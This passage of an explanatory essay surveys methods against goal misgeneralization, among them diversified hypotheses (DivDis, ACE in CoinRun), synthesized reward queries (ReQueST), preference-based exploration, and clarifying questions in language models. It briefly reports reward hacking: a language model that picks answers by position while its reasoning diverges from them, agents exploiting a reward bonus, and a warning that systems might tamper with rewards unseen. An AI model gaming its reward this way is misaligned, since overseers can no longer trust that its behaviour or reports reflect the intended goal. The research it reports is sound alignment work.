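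The gain was much smaller on chest X-rays. Many patients with a collapsed lung already have a chest drain as treatment, so a classifier can learn to detect drains instead of the disease. DivDis raised the score for patients without a drain from 0.717 to 0.737, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. To get this result, Lee and colleagues balanced the unlabelled images so that half showed a drain, which they could do only because they already knew that drains were the proxy.

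They also worked out how many randomly chosen labels are enough to find the best head. If there are N heads, and the best has an error rate at least Δ below the next best, the number needed to pick it with probability 1 − δ is

m = 2(ln 2N − ln δ) / Δ²

For a gap of 0.5 and a 95% chance of success, choosing between two heads takes 36 labels, and choosing among 64 takes only 63. Labeling images that the heads disagree on reduces the number needed, and one label was enough in the test with digits and vehicles. A person can therefore choose from many hypotheses with fairly few labels, as long as one hypothesis is right and clearly better than the rest.

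### One choice between two goals in CoinRun

A reward function that separates rewarded states from unrewarded ones is a kind of classifier, so diversification can also apply to an agent's goal. Armstrong and colleagues tried this in CoinRun with ACE ("algorithm for concept extrapolation"), which they developed at the company Aligned AI.

The company had already demonstrated a similar method on images. In *Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation*, Leask, Armstrong and Gorman trained a classifier on bright photographs of tanks and dark photographs of empty forests, and it learned to tell bright from dark. Their algorithm then used unlabelled photographs to find a second hypothesis. A person could tell which hypothesis was about tanks by looking at the two photographs on which the hypotheses disagreed most.

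The ACE agent in CoinRun first trained on levels with the coin at the right end. It then explored 50 levels without reward, with the coin in random places. It mostly moved right, and it saved the images from the first 50 time steps of each level. ACE compared these images with rewarded and unrewarded ones from the original training and produced two reward hypotheses, which corresponded to "go right" and "get the coin".

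A person then saw two images, each scoring highly under a different hypothesis, and picked the one that showed the intended goal. This choice gave the agent one bit of information. The agent then used the chosen hypothesis as its reward function and trained for another 100,000 time steps in levels with moved coins. The standard agent's original training was 2,000 times as long. A "prudent" version of the ACE agent skipped the question and maximized the average of the two hypotheses.

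| Agent | Coins collected | Gain over the script |
|---|---|---|
| Script that always heads right | 55.5% | |
| Standard agent | 59.1% | 3.6 points |
| ACE agent, average of both hypotheses | 65.4% | 9.9 points |
| ACE agent, after a person's choice | 71.7% | 16.2 points |

Armstrong and colleagues tested the trained agents on 50,000 levels, so chance differences in which levels were selected would change a score by only about 0.2 points. But they give one score for each type of agent and don't report how much it varies between training runs. In one level they examined, the standard agent kept jumping against the right wall even though the coin was behind the agent, while the ACE agent went back for the coin. In another, the coin was close to some monsters, and the standard agent stayed away. The ACE agent went straight to the coin, and reaching it ended the level before the monsters could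 get to the agent.

The ACE agent still missed 28% of the coins. No agent in the comparison had trained on the true reward in levels with moved coins, so it is unclear how many misses came from errors in the learned reward function rather than from the difficulty of the levels.

The scores give a rough idea of what the person's answer was worth. Suppose an agent that retrained on "go right" would do about as well as the standard agent. If the person picks the right image with probability p, the expected score from asking is

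71.7p + 59.1(1 − p)

This is higher than the prudent agent's 65.4% whenever p is above 0.5, so in this game asking would beat averaging as long as the person does better than chance. A person who is right 90% of the time would bring the expected score to 70.4%. Averaging is also weak when the two goals conflict. If the agent can reach the coin or the right end but not both, each option is worth 0.5 under the average, so the agent has no reason to prefer the coin.

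Armstrong and colleagues say that ACE uses no new reward information in the new levels. This is true of the prudent agent, but the score of 71.7% depended on a person saying which reward function was correct. The researchers expected later versions to make this choice without help. But both hypotheses fit every reward the agent has received, and more play in levels without rewards would not change that. An agent that chose by itself would need another basis for the choice, such as an assumption about which goals people tend to have.

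Two hypotheses were enough because the researchers had picked a game with a known ambiguity between two goals. ACE's 50 levels could not distinguish "go right" from a third candidate, "go to the wall", but this did not matter here because neither was the intended goal. In an unfamiliar task, nobody would know how many hypotheses to ask for or whether the omitted ones mattered.

In the press article *A one-year-old U.K. startup says it’s achieved a major breakthrough in AI*, Kahn (2023) gave a slightly different account. He wrote that ACE itself tests which hypothesis better explains the new data, and he did not mention the person's choice. Armstrong told him that 25 levels were enough for good progress. The company was aiming for a system that works out the right objective the first time it meets unfamiliar data.

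### How ACE makes its hypotheses differ

In 2023, Armstrong and colleagues described ACE as proprietary and did not explain how it formed its two hypotheses. Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues published a version for image and text classifiers in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (2025).

It differs from DivDis in how much disagreement it looks for. Two independent heads that each output "yes" half the time will disagree on half of the unlabelled examples. If the real candidates differ on only a tenth of them, DivDis pushes its heads to disagree on many examples that are not ambiguous. This would probably be a problem in CoinRun, where "go right" and "get the coin" give different rewards only when the character is at the coin or at the right end.

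With ACE, the designer sets a minimum rate of disagreement instead. Suppose there are 1,000 unlabelled images, two heads and a minimum of 10%. ACE looks for 50 images that the first head should label "no" and the second "yes", and 50 for the reverse. It scores each image by multiplying the probabilities that the heads currently give those labels, and picks the images with the highest scores. If the first head gives an image a 30% chance of "yes" and the second gives it 60%, the image scores 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 for "no, yes". An image that both heads rate at 90% scores 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09.

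ACE then trains the heads to disagree more confidently on the 50 highest-scoring images in each direction, but not on the rest. It repeats the selection as training continues. This way, a small accidental difference between the heads can grow into two distinct concepts. In practice, the minimum starts at zero and rises gradually.

Daniels and colleagues compared the methods on six datasets and varied how often the two real concepts disagreed, from 10% of the unlabelled examples to all of them. With the minimum disagreement rate set to 10%, ACE did best when the true rate was also 10%, and its accuracy fell as the true rate rose. With the minimum set to 50%, it did best at true rates of 50% and above but poorly below that. A designer therefore needs a rough idea of how often the candidate goals disagree. Daniels and colleagues offer a way to estimate this from the training results without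 new labels.

In ACE, training for confident disagreement moves the boundary between "yes" and "no" into regions with few examples. Daniels and colleagues assume that the boundaries of human concepts lie in such regions too. If the distinction people intended ran through a dense cluster of similar cases, ACE would tend to miss it.

The published version lets others check the method, but most of its experiments are on classification. The CoinRun scores still cover only one game and come from the method's developers, and no independent replication appears to have been published.

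### When the intended goal is missing

If none of the hypotheses matches the intended goal, a person can only choose a wrong one. Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, therefore consider forming the hypotheses the most critical stage. They tested DivDis and a related method, D-BAT, which trains its hypotheses to disagree as much as possible. Accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points when the rate of disagreement in the unlabelled data did not suit the method, even though they assumed that someone would always select the best available hypothesis.

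Making hypotheses differ does not ensure that any of them is right. If each of 100 unlabelled images can have one of two labels, there are 2¹⁰⁰ ways to label the set, or about 10³⁰, and a flexible enough network could fit any of these along with the training data. Benoit and colleagues prove that there can be 199 hypotheses, any two of which disagree on at least half of the images, with none right about more than half.

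Real heads usually do better than this because neural networks learn some patterns more readily than others. The results therefore depend on which network the designer picks. The second-best combination of network design and prior training scored 10 to 20 points below the best, and the best combination differed between datasets. Using more hypotheses did not close the gap. On the bird photographs, DivDis with the second-best network scored 49.4% with two hypotheses and 48.4% with five.

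Which network does better also depends on the unlabelled data. Benoit and colleagues built two sets of unlabelled images for the same task and ran D-BAT on both. Switching from the first set to the second lowered a simple network's accuracy from 89.2% to 55.4% and raised a more elaborate network's from 56.7% to 77.0%.

Lee and colleagues found that more heads can help when the data contains more patterns. They trained DivDis on collages of four small pictures, each from a different dataset and each enough on its own to predict the label perfectly. Using four heads instead of two raised the best accuracy on the house-number pictures from 66.5% to 75.1%. But on the hardest pictures, photographs of everyday objects, even four heads reached only 53.4%, barely better than guessing. A classifier trained on the correct labels for these photographs could reach 68.7%, so the pattern was learnable.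 A person who wanted the classifier to use the everyday objects would have had no useful head to choose.

### An agent that does not register the coin

A trained agent may lack even the features it needs to form the right hypothesis. Trinh and colleagues found signs of this when they let a CoinRun agent ask an expert for help on 1,000 levels with moved coins. Each request replaced the agent's action with the expert's for one time step. The agent did not learn from the help, so it would need an expert available for as long as it was in use, whereas the ACE agent needed a person only once.

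Trinh and colleagues tried five measures of the agent's uncertainty about its next action, such as the probability of its most likely action. They set the thresholds for asking from the agent's behaviour in ordinary levels. For example, the agent might ask whenever its confidence was in the lowest 20% of its confidence values from those levels, which led it to ask about 20% of the time. All five measures did about equally well, and all did worse than asking at random.

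Trinh and colleagues trained two helpers to decide when the agent should ask. Both produced much better results than any other method, and better results than the expert playing alone. One helper received only the agent's internal features and had the agent ask mostly near ledges, so it scored highly by using a proxy of its own. A good score is therefore weak evidence that an agent has identified the coin, so it matters that Armstrong and colleagues also looked at individual levels.

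If the agent's features do not represent the coin, as Trinh and colleagues concluded, no method that builds hypotheses on those features can recover the intended goal. Write φ(x) for the features the agent computes from a screen x. Any reward hypothesis built on them has the form

R(x) = g(φ(x))

Let x and x′ be two screens that are identical except that only x has a coin. If the agent does not register coins, then φ(x) = φ(x′), so g(φ(x)) = g(φ(x′)) for every function g, and every hypothesis gives the two screens the same reward. Adding more heads, pushing them further apart or asking a wiser person would not change this, because no head can express "get the coin".

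The evidence that the helper kept no trace of the coin is indirect. Its behaviour shows that it didn't use the coin, but it might have kept a faint trace that was harder to learn from than the ledges. The coin may also have slightly influenced Langosco and colleagues' agents. But "get the coin" would still be a difficult hypothesis to form from a faint trace.

ACE could find the coin because it worked from images of the game instead of the trained agent's features. It also had a record of which images had earned a reward, and the character was at a coin in all of these. Both advantages probably mattered, because images alone were not enough in Trinh and colleagues' experiments. Their detector for unfamiliar observations used raw images but barely outperformed the methods that used the agent's uncertainty. They suspect the coin takes up too few pixels to stand out from changes in the background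 and monsters.

DivDis can also learn some missing features, because it trains the shared part of the network along with the heads. A designer who adds new heads to a finished agent without retraining the rest cannot do this. If the person could answer "neither", the designer would at least learn that the right hypothesis was missing. More questions about the same hypotheses would not help, so the designer would then have to retrain the features or start from a different network.

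A language model may be better able to form both hypotheses than the CoinRun agent. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes a model trained on multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always option A. The model learned to choose by position, much as the CoinRun agents learned to go right, and the training separated its reasoning from the answer it selected. If its reasoning still leads to the correct answer, the model can represent the intended goal while acting on the proxy. Diversification could then form both hypotheses from unlabelled questions whose correct answer is not option A, and labelling one of those questions would be enough to choose between them.

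## Asking for feedback where candidate rewards disagree

The ACE agent asked a person one question, about two images it had already seen. A learner can also keep asking, and choose each question by looking for cases where its reward hypotheses give different scores. If it has a model of how its world works, it can make up new cases like these and show them to a person before it acts.

*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a runaway train that the driver can divert onto another track. One possible user wants to minimize the number of people hurt, and another objects to harming anyone by diverting the train. They agree when the other track is empty or has more people on it than the current one. They disagree only when the other track has some people on it, but fewer than the current one. Such junctions are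 rare, so a learner that waits for one may never find out which user it has. The paper's system would instead construct a hypothetical junction of this kind and ask the user about it.

### How ReQueST invents its questions

The system is called ReQueST, short for "reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization". It starts by collecting experience without any feedback, in these experiments by acting at random, and trains a model that predicts what each action leads to. It then searches this model for trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions, that would be useful to ask about. A person labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe, and four neural networks learn to predict the labels. The cycle repeats until the person is satisfied with the predictions. Only then does the agent act, using the world model to plan and the learned labels as its reward:

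R = p(good)·R(good) + p(neutral)·R(neutral) + p(unsafe)·R(unsafe)

Each p is the average probability that the four networks give to a label. In one task, the labels are worth 1, 0 and −10. If a place is either good or unsafe, the agent gains by visiting it only when the probability of "unsafe" is below 1 in 11, or about 9%.

Ideally each question would have the highest possible value of information, but working that out means predicting how the agent would behave after every possible answer. Reddy and colleagues instead use four simpler targets and generate one trajectory for each in every round.

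| The search looks for | Purpose |
|---|---|
| High disagreement between the networks | Get labels that are likely to change the predictions |
| High predicted reward | Catch behaviour that the networks wrongly score as good |
| Low predicted reward | Add examples of unsafe states, which are rare in ordinary data |
| Novelty, whatever the reward | Cover more kinds of behaviour, especially early on |

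Disagreement is the average distance between each network's prediction and the average of all four, using a standard measure called the KL divergence. A simplified case with only two labels, "safe" and "unsafe", shows what it picks up:

| Probability of "unsafe" from each network | Average | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 10%, 10%, 90%, 90% | 50% | 0.53 bits |
| 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 10%, 10%, 10%, 10% | 10% | 0 |

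The search would select the first state for feedback. It would not select the second, where all four networks give equally uncertain predictions, or the third, even if that state is in fact unsafe.

The search also has to produce a trajectory that a person can judge, so it maximizes one of the four targets plus λ times the log-probability of the trajectory under the world model. A large λ keeps the trajectory realistic, while a small one allows stranger trajectories that may be more informative.

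### Finding a trap without falling into it

Reddy and colleagues tested ReQueST with simulated users, programs that labelled states correctly. In their clearest test, an agent moved around a square containing a goal and a trap. It was trained from the lower left corner, where it rarely came near the trap, then tested from the upper right corner, with the trap between it and the goal. The baselines could get labels only for states they had reached in training, either by acting at random or by pursuing the reward they had learned so far.

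ReQueST learned to classify every unsafe state as unsafe, and its agent never entered the trap. The baselines learned to recognise none of the unsafe states, and their agents failed 75% of the time. The queries also corrected a mistake about the goal. The first labelled examples showed neutral states in the lower left and good ones further up and to the right, so the networks predicted that states even further in that direction, past the goal, would be better still. The search for high predicted reward proposed such states, the simulated user labelled them neutral, and later proposals moved back inside the goal.

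This test suited ReQueST because the world model was written by hand and each question was about a single jump from the starting corner to any position in the square. Questions could therefore cover the trap without ReQueST having to find a way there. The test shows that asking about an unreachable state can prevent a mistake after deployment, but not that a learner could build a good enough world model by itself.

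The other two tasks were harder for the model. One was to recognise handwritten digits. Questions drawn from the training environment covered only the digits 5 to 9, and the test used 0 to 4. ReQueST did much better than the baseline, although its image generator had trained on all ten digits. The other task was a racing game seen as images, with the same starting conditions in training and testing. ReQueST did better there too, mostly because the baselines' questions seldom covered driving off the road.

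When Reddy and colleagues tested the digit and navigation systems in their training conditions instead, ReQueST did no better than the baselines or did worse. Real experience is more useful than invented experience if the agent will only meet the same situations again, but invented questions help when deployment will bring new situations, which is when goal misgeneralization becomes a danger.

The most useful kind of question varied by task. Leaving out the questions about disagreement hurt performance on digits and in navigation, where leaving out any one of the other kinds made no difference. In the racing game, leaving out the questions about low predicted reward hurt most. The best λ also varied. Navigation required unrealistic jumps, but realistic trajectories worked best in the racing game, where unrealistic images were hard to interpret.

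### Real people and a three-dimensional world

A learner that acts at random to build its world model may visit unsafe states. Reddy and colleagues suggested learning the model from careful human demonstrations instead, and Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) tried this in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*. Their agent saw a simulated arena in first person and had to eat three apples, one of them behind a gate that opened when the agent stepped on a button. In one version the arena had no walls, so the agent could fall off the edge.

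Twenty contractors spent 160 hours moving around the arena, with instructions to explore it thoroughly without falling. A network was trained on about 15,000 short recordings of this exploration to predict the next images from the agent's actions. Another contractor then watched videos generated by the network and drew a curve under each to show how well the agent was doing at each moment. This took eight hours for 500 videos of random behaviour and two hours for 200 videos chosen for high or low predicted reward. Rahtz and colleagues did not use disagreement to choose the videos.

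| Agent | Apples eaten, out of 3 | Falls |
|---|---|---|
| ReQueST | 2 on average | 3 to 20 times fewer than standard training |
| Standard reinforcement learning, given the true reward | 3 | Over 900 before it learned to stay on |
| Random movement | 1 on average | In about half of test episodes |

All the falls during ReQueST's training were mistakes by the contractors. Removing the recordings with falls and collecting new curves for the retrained world model made little difference to the final agent's safety. This suggests the agent can learn to avoid an edge from people who never went over it. But the edge comes into view before anyone falls. Rahtz and colleagues contrast this with a robot holding a porcelain cup above a stone floor, where there is nothing between the safe state and the unsafe one, and so no near misses to learn from.

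The agent still missed apples, and Rahtz and colleagues traced the errors by running the world model by hand from the states where the agent failed. Apples appeared and disappeared in the predicted images, and the predicted reward rose and fell with them. Another error came from a bonus the researchers had added. The curves rewarded being near an apple, which would have led the agent to stand beside one indefinitely, so the researchers gave a bonus whenever the predicted reward was high and then suddenly dropped, as it would after the agent ate the apple. Sometimes the agent walked up to an apple, turned sharply away to trigger the bonus, then turned back and repeated this.

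They had hoped to evaluate an agent using only the world model's predictions before using it, but the world model was not accurate enough. The reward model's error on held-out curves was also a poor predictor of the agent's performance, so they chose the training settings by trying agents in the "real" arena. They note that this would not be possible in a task where failures have serious consequences.

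### Going to look

ReQueST's agent asks about imagined states because visiting them might be dangerous. If the environment is a simulator or the risks are small, the agent can visit states instead of imagining them, which avoids errors from a learned world model. Two methods for simulated robots work this way.

Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, started from the problem that an untrained robot moves at random, so a person who compares two clips of it learns little and can teach it little. Before asking anything, their robot therefore spends 10,000 time steps seeking variety. For each state, it receives a bonus equal to the logarithm of the distance to a nearby state among those it has already visited, so it earns more in places unlike the ones it knows. A teacher then compares pairs of one-second clips, and a reward model learns to predict the comparisons with the Bradley–Terry formula:

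P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(r₁) / [exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)]

where r₁ and r₂ are the total rewards of the clips. Totals of 2 and 1 give the first clip a 73% chance. Whenever the reward model changes, PEBBLE rescores all of the robot's past experience, so that none of it goes to waste.

In three walking and running tasks, PEBBLE matched a robot trained directly on the true reward after 1,400 comparisons from a scripted teacher. An earlier method did not match its own true-reward equivalent even with 2,100. For a four-legged robot, choosing clips on which three reward models disagreed worked better than choosing clips at random. It did not work better for two simpler robots, apparently because random clips were informative enough.

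A two-legged robot trained on the benchmark's own reward function earned the maximum score by walking on one leg. With 200 comparisons from the researchers themselves, it learned to use both legs. The reward function did not distinguish between the two ways of walking, but a person who saw both could tell which was intended.

PEBBLE's first exploration ignores the question of what the teacher wants. Liang, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, added a bonus, called RUNE, for visiting states where the reward models disagree. The agent maximizes

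R = mean + β × standard deviation

over the predictions of three reward models, and β shrinks as training goes on. Suppose the models score one state 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and another 0.6 each. The means are 0.5 and 0.6, and the standard deviations are 0.33 and 0. When β is 0.5, the first state is worth 0.66 to the agent and the second 0.6, so the agent goes to the disputed one, and the teacher may then see clips of it. When β has fallen to 0.1, the first state is worth 0.53, and the agent prefers the one that all three models rate well.

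This is the kind of incentive Hubinger said designers would have to supply, because it rewards the agent for gathering data about which goal is right. Liang and colleagues found that RUNE generally helped more than three novelty bonuses did. The table gives the final success rates for PEBBLE with and without RUNE on several simulated robot-arm tasks, again with a scripted teacher.

| Task | Comparisons | PEBBLE | PEBBLE with RUNE |
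|---|---|---|---|
| Sweep Into | 10,000 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Sweep Into | 5,000 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Door Unlock | 5,000 | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| Door Open | 2,000 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Drawer Open | 5,000 | 0.94 | 0.99 |

Each figure is the average of only five runs. The first 0.80 has a standard deviation of 0.4, which is what four complete successes and one complete failure would give, so the improvement there may depend on a single run. The effect is in the same direction across the tasks, but its size is uncertain.

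### Questions that would change what the agent does

Disagreement about rewards is not always worth resolving. Suppose a robot can bring its user either tea or coffee. Its four equally likely reward hypotheses differ on which drink the user prefers and on whether the user likes pears, but no pears are within reach.

| Hypothesis | User wants | Likes pears | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1 | Tea | Yes | X: bring tea |
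| H2 | Tea | No | X: bring tea |
| H3 | Coffee | Yes | Y: bring coffee |
| H4 | Coffee | No | Y: bring coffee |

Asking about pears separates H1 and H3 from H2 and H4, while asking about drinks separates H1 and H2 from H3 and H4. Either answer rules out half of the hypotheses, which provides one bit of information about the reward, so a learner that only reduces its uncertainty about the reward has no reason to prefer one question over the other. But after the answer about pears, tea and coffee are still equally likely, and the robot will bring the wrong drink half the time, just as before. After the answer about drinks, it will always bring the right one.

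Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues (2021), in *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a method, IDRL, that would ask about the drinks. It draws several reward functions at random from those the learner considers plausible and finds a good policy for each. From these it takes the two policies, π₁ and π₂, whose difference in total reward is most uncertain. It then asks whichever question is expected to reveal the most about that difference,

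G(π₁) − G(π₂)

where G is the total reward a policy would earn. Anything that both policies do equally often cancels out. In one of their examples, a robot has time for four steps in a small grid with a cherry, a pear, an apple and some corn. Both of the routes that could be best pass the cherry, and neither reaches the pear. The routes therefore differ only in the apple and the corn, and the robot needs two questions instead of four.

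In larger tests, a simulated swimmer or four-legged "ant" had to move along a corridor and stop at a certain point. The learner could ask a program to rate 20 clips. The table gives the regret of the resulting policy, averaged over 30 runs.

| Method | Swimmer | Ant | Approximate running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDRL, policies updated after every question | 2.4 | 2.2 | 40 hours |
| IDRL, policies fixed at the start | 7.6 | 12 | 10 to 20 hours |
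| Clips chosen at random | 11.8 | 15 | 2 to 3 hours |
| Clips chosen to reduce uncertainty about the reward | 13.3 | 17.2 | 2 to 3 hours |

Choosing questions to reduce uncertainty about the reward in general did slightly worse than choosing them at random, because it asked about parts of the corridor that were irrelevant to the next policy improvement. IDRL first asked about clips near the starting point, then about clips further along as the policy improved. Its policies were much better even though its reward model was not necessarily more accurate overall. IDRL needed more computing time, which is worthwhile when a person's answers cost more than the extra computing. A version for larger neural networks, tested on eight standard tasks with 1,400 comparisons, learned faster on average but did worse than random questions on a few tasks.

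This efficiency depends on the agent staying in one environment. If someone puts a bowl of pears next to the robot, the question it skipped becomes relevant. In CoinRun with the coin always at the end, "go right" and "get the coin" lead to the same policy, so IDRL would make no queries to tell them apart, and the agent would run past the coin if it were later moved. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that their reward models might not generalize well and suggest looking for policies that do well over a range of environments. The regret rule that Kleine Buening and colleagues used for demonstrations does something similar. In either case, someone has to specify in advance which environments the answers are meant to cover.

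### From labels to open questions

Choosing what to ask has been studied for longer under the name of active learning, in which a model picks the examples that a person will label. Tamkin, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) asked in *Active Learning Helps Pretrained Models Learn the Intended Task* whether active learning helps when the labels so far fit several tasks. In their illustration, a classifier trained on red squares and blue circles could have learned colour or shape, and only an example such as a blue square would show which it had learned.

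They compared models pretrained on large general datasets with models trained from scratch. Both could ask for labels on the examples they were least sure about. This let the pretrained models use up to five times fewer labels than they needed with random examples, while the others gained nothing or did worse. The pretrained models chose examples with unusual combinations of features, such as rare product categories or odd backgrounds, which could distinguish the candidate tasks. A simple linear test also detected these features much more easily in the pretrained models' internal representations. By contrast, Trinh and colleagues found that a CoinRun agent whose representation seemed to lack the coin did not ask for help at the coin. Pretraining may supply the features a learner needs before it can use its uncertainty to choose the right question.

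A language model can ask about more than examples. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023) introduced "generative active task elicitation", in which the model asks a person free-form questions and uses the answers in later decisions. People often find it hard to write down what they want, partly because they haven't thought about every case. The model can raise cases they would have left out of a prompt, or ask about the rule itself. In the example of the red squares and blue circles, asking "Does the colour matter, or the shape?" would settle the matter without using a blue square. ReQueST invents a situation and asks for a label, while here the model also chooses the form of the question. The paper concludes that such questions overcome many of the difficulties of using prompts or labelled examples.

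### Models that recognise ambiguity and answer anyway

Language models have improved a lot since then, but in October 2026 *Let Me Clarify* still described clarifying questions as scarce in practice. Failure to notice ambiguity does not seem to be the reason. In *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026), models could recognise ambiguity when asked directly whether a question was ambiguous and in what way. One example was "What is the flower of the dead in Spanish?", which could be a request for a literal translation. But when the models simply had to answer, they rarely revealed any doubt. Giving them retrieved documents made them less likely to ask for more information, whether or not the question was ambiguous.

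Shah's uncertain agent would ask whenever the answer was worth the effort. These models seem to know what the user might mean, but nothing has made asking worthwhile for them. Suppose a question has two readings, with probabilities of 60% and 40%, and a correct answer earns 1. If asking reduces the reward by 0.1, as testing did in the maze, an assistant that asks and then answers correctly gets 0.9, while one that guesses the likelier reading gets 0.6 on average. But if training scores only the first reply, asking gets 0, so guessing is always the better strategy. *Knowing but Not Showing* therefore recommends training objectives that reward models for expressing uncertainty and asking questions, as well as for accurate answers.

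Some recent methods do this by playing out the rest of the conversation. *Let Me Clarify* describes one in which the model proposes several clarifying questions, simulated users reply, and the model gives its final answers. Each question's score depends on how accurate those answers are. Direct preference optimization, which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected responses, then trains the model to favor the higher-scoring responses. In the example above, a question that raises accuracy from 60% to 100% would score higher than one about something already clear. Another method trains models on contrasting examples of when to ask and when to answer. *Let Me Clarify* also points out that what needs clarifying varies between people, so a model that asks everyone the same questions will bother some of them unnecessarily.

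The user also has to be able to answer the question. In *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025), a model first lists the possible readings of a request with an answer to each, then writes an open-ended question. A second model produces the replies that different users might give, and the first model answers each reply. One example asks which state a place belonged to, and the answer for one reading is the Holy Roman Empire. To get that answer, a user would have to specify the 14th century, which someone who does not know the history might not think to do. Showing the user several readings with their answers avoids this problem, because choosing from a list takes less knowledge than supplying the missing detail.

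A model can ask a good question and still answer badly after the user replies. *Clarification Is Not Enough* (2026) tests LLaMA and Qwen models separately on deciding when to ask and on using the reply. Before further training, the models failed completely on ambiguous questions. Fine-tuning on examples raised their accuracy to a high level, but the paper identifies answering after the clarification as the remaining bottleneck. In the calculation with two readings, asking beats guessing only if the model is right more than 70% of the time once it has the user's reply.

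### Which answers people get to compare

The feedback that matters most for a language model's goals comes from paid raters during training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns from the comparisons, and developers train the language model to score highly on the reward model. In online RLHF, the updated language model then produces new pairs and the cycle repeats. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) notes that these pairs are usually generated passively, relying only on the randomness in the model's answers.

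Raters therefore rarely judge a rare kind of answer. If a model asks a clarifying question in one answer out of a thousand, then 1,000 pairs will contain about two such answers. Even if raters strongly prefer them, the reward model will have almost no data from which to learn this. This may be part of why models rarely ask clarifying questions, although the papers on exploration do not test it.

*Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) defines exploration here as choosing the comparisons that best reduce uncertainty about the reward. A common approach, optimism, adds a bonus for uncertainty to the predicted reward, much as RUNE does, so that the model produces answers that might turn out to be very good. The paper argues that earlier guarantees for such methods were weak because the bound on regret could grow exponentially with some of the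 model's parameters. It proposes a different way of sampling answers, for which the bound grows only polynomially. If such a parameter doubled from 10 to 20, a bound that depends on its square would grow fourfold, while an exponential bound would grow about 22,000-fold. These are worst-case bounds, so a method may do much better in practice.

Another approach directly chooses which answers to compare. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) keeps a range of plausible values for the reward model's final scores instead of one. It pairs the answer that currently looks best with a rival. In its exploratory mode, it chooses the rival whose probability of winning varies most across the plausible reward models. A setting α controls how much weight this variation gets relative to how likely the rival is to be good.

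An example shows why it measures the variation and not just how close the alternatives appear to be to the current best answer. The learner has two equally likely reward hypotheses and two possible alternatives to that answer.

| | Chance of winning under hypothesis 1 | Under hypothesis 2 | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival B | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Rival C | 90% | 10% | 50% | 0.16 |

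The result for B is equally likely under both hypotheses, so it leaves the odds at 1:1, while a win for C moves them to 9:1 for hypothesis 1. PEBBLE's default rule, which picks pairs whose predicted result is closest to 50%, would rate B and C equally because the predictions for both average about 50% across the hypotheses.

These methods aim to get more out of each comparison, which is not quite the same as finding the intended goal. Optimism in particular favours answers that might score highly, so it does little to resolve disagreements about how bad a bad answer is. Those disagreements may matter a great deal if the model faces a situation with only bad options.

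### When the reward models agree and are wrong

None of the methods that look for disagreement can learn from a case where the reward models all give the same wrong score, because it looks the same as a case where they all give the right one. In the third row of the KL table, for example, every network puts the probability of "unsafe" at 10%, but the state could be a meadow or the edge of a cliff.

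The way researchers build the models makes this more likely. ReQueST's four networks train on the same labels and differ only in their random starting values. RUNE's three networks also share their labels, though each gets them in a different random order. Networks like these tend to learn the same easy features, which is why DivDis had to train its classifiers to differ.

By a rough calculation, a few extra networks help little. Suppose each training run on ordinary CoinRun levels has some chance, independent of the others, of producing a reward model that rewards going right. If the chance is 80%, four models will all do so 41% of the time. If it is 99%, they will all do so 96% of the time, and it would take 69 models to have an even chance that at least one differs. If the networks can't represent the coin, no number of them will produce a model that rewards reaching it.

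Reddy and colleagues' baselines came close to this failure. They also had four networks, trained on states near the starting corner, and the combined prediction identified no position in the trap as unsafe. The experiment did not record how much the individual networks agreed there.

ReQueST is partly protected because three of its four kinds of question don't depend on disagreement. Showing a person what the networks score most highly can expose a mistake they all share, as it did when the networks gave high scores to going past the goal. Reddy and colleagues also suggest that if the person can easily answer the questions that are hardest for the networks, this is a sign the networks need more labels.

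The safeguard depends on λ, however. For example, four reward models might all have learned "go right" from levels with the coin at the end. If the search has to stay realistic, its highest-scoring trajectory will show the character at the right end of a level with the coin beside it, because every training level looks like that. The person will label it good, and the shared mistake will remain. If the search can produce less realistic images, the coin may be missing, and the person will correct the models. But nothing steers the search toward leaving out the coin, and in the racing game unrealistic images were hard to interpret. The person also has to be able to recognise the problem. Rahtz and colleagues warn that future systems might tamper with their rewards in ways people can't see, in which case showing them the trajectory would not help.

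Asking about randomly chosen situations is cruder than asking where the models disagree, but it can catch mistakes that all the models share. If they are all wrong about the same 1% of situations, 300 random questions have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. A single well-aimed question could find the same mistake, but the agent may never ask it. Trinh and colleagues' agent did better when it asked for help at random than when it asked because it was unsure. In Reddy and colleagues' tests, random samples from the world model also worked for digits and navigation, though more slowly, but they did much worse in the racing game. It would probably be sensible to aim most questions at disagreement and choose the rest at random.

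A language model can also share a mistaken assumption with its simulated users. When a model learns to ask questions by practising on another language model, it is rewarded only for questions that matter to the users the other model simulates. If both models take "book the usual table" to mean the restaurant the user visits most, every simulated user will accept that, and the model won't be rewarded for asking for clarification. It then won't ask a real user who meant the table by the window.

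## Exploring motives when training language models

When trained on coding problems, a language model that wants to help and one that only wants a high score may write the same program, so a person comparing the programs would have no reason to prefer either. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* (Riché, Gillioz and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes that developers decide which motives a model tries out in training, instead of leaving the choice to feedback. The post appeared in March, and four of its eight authors also worked on experiments relevant to its argument.

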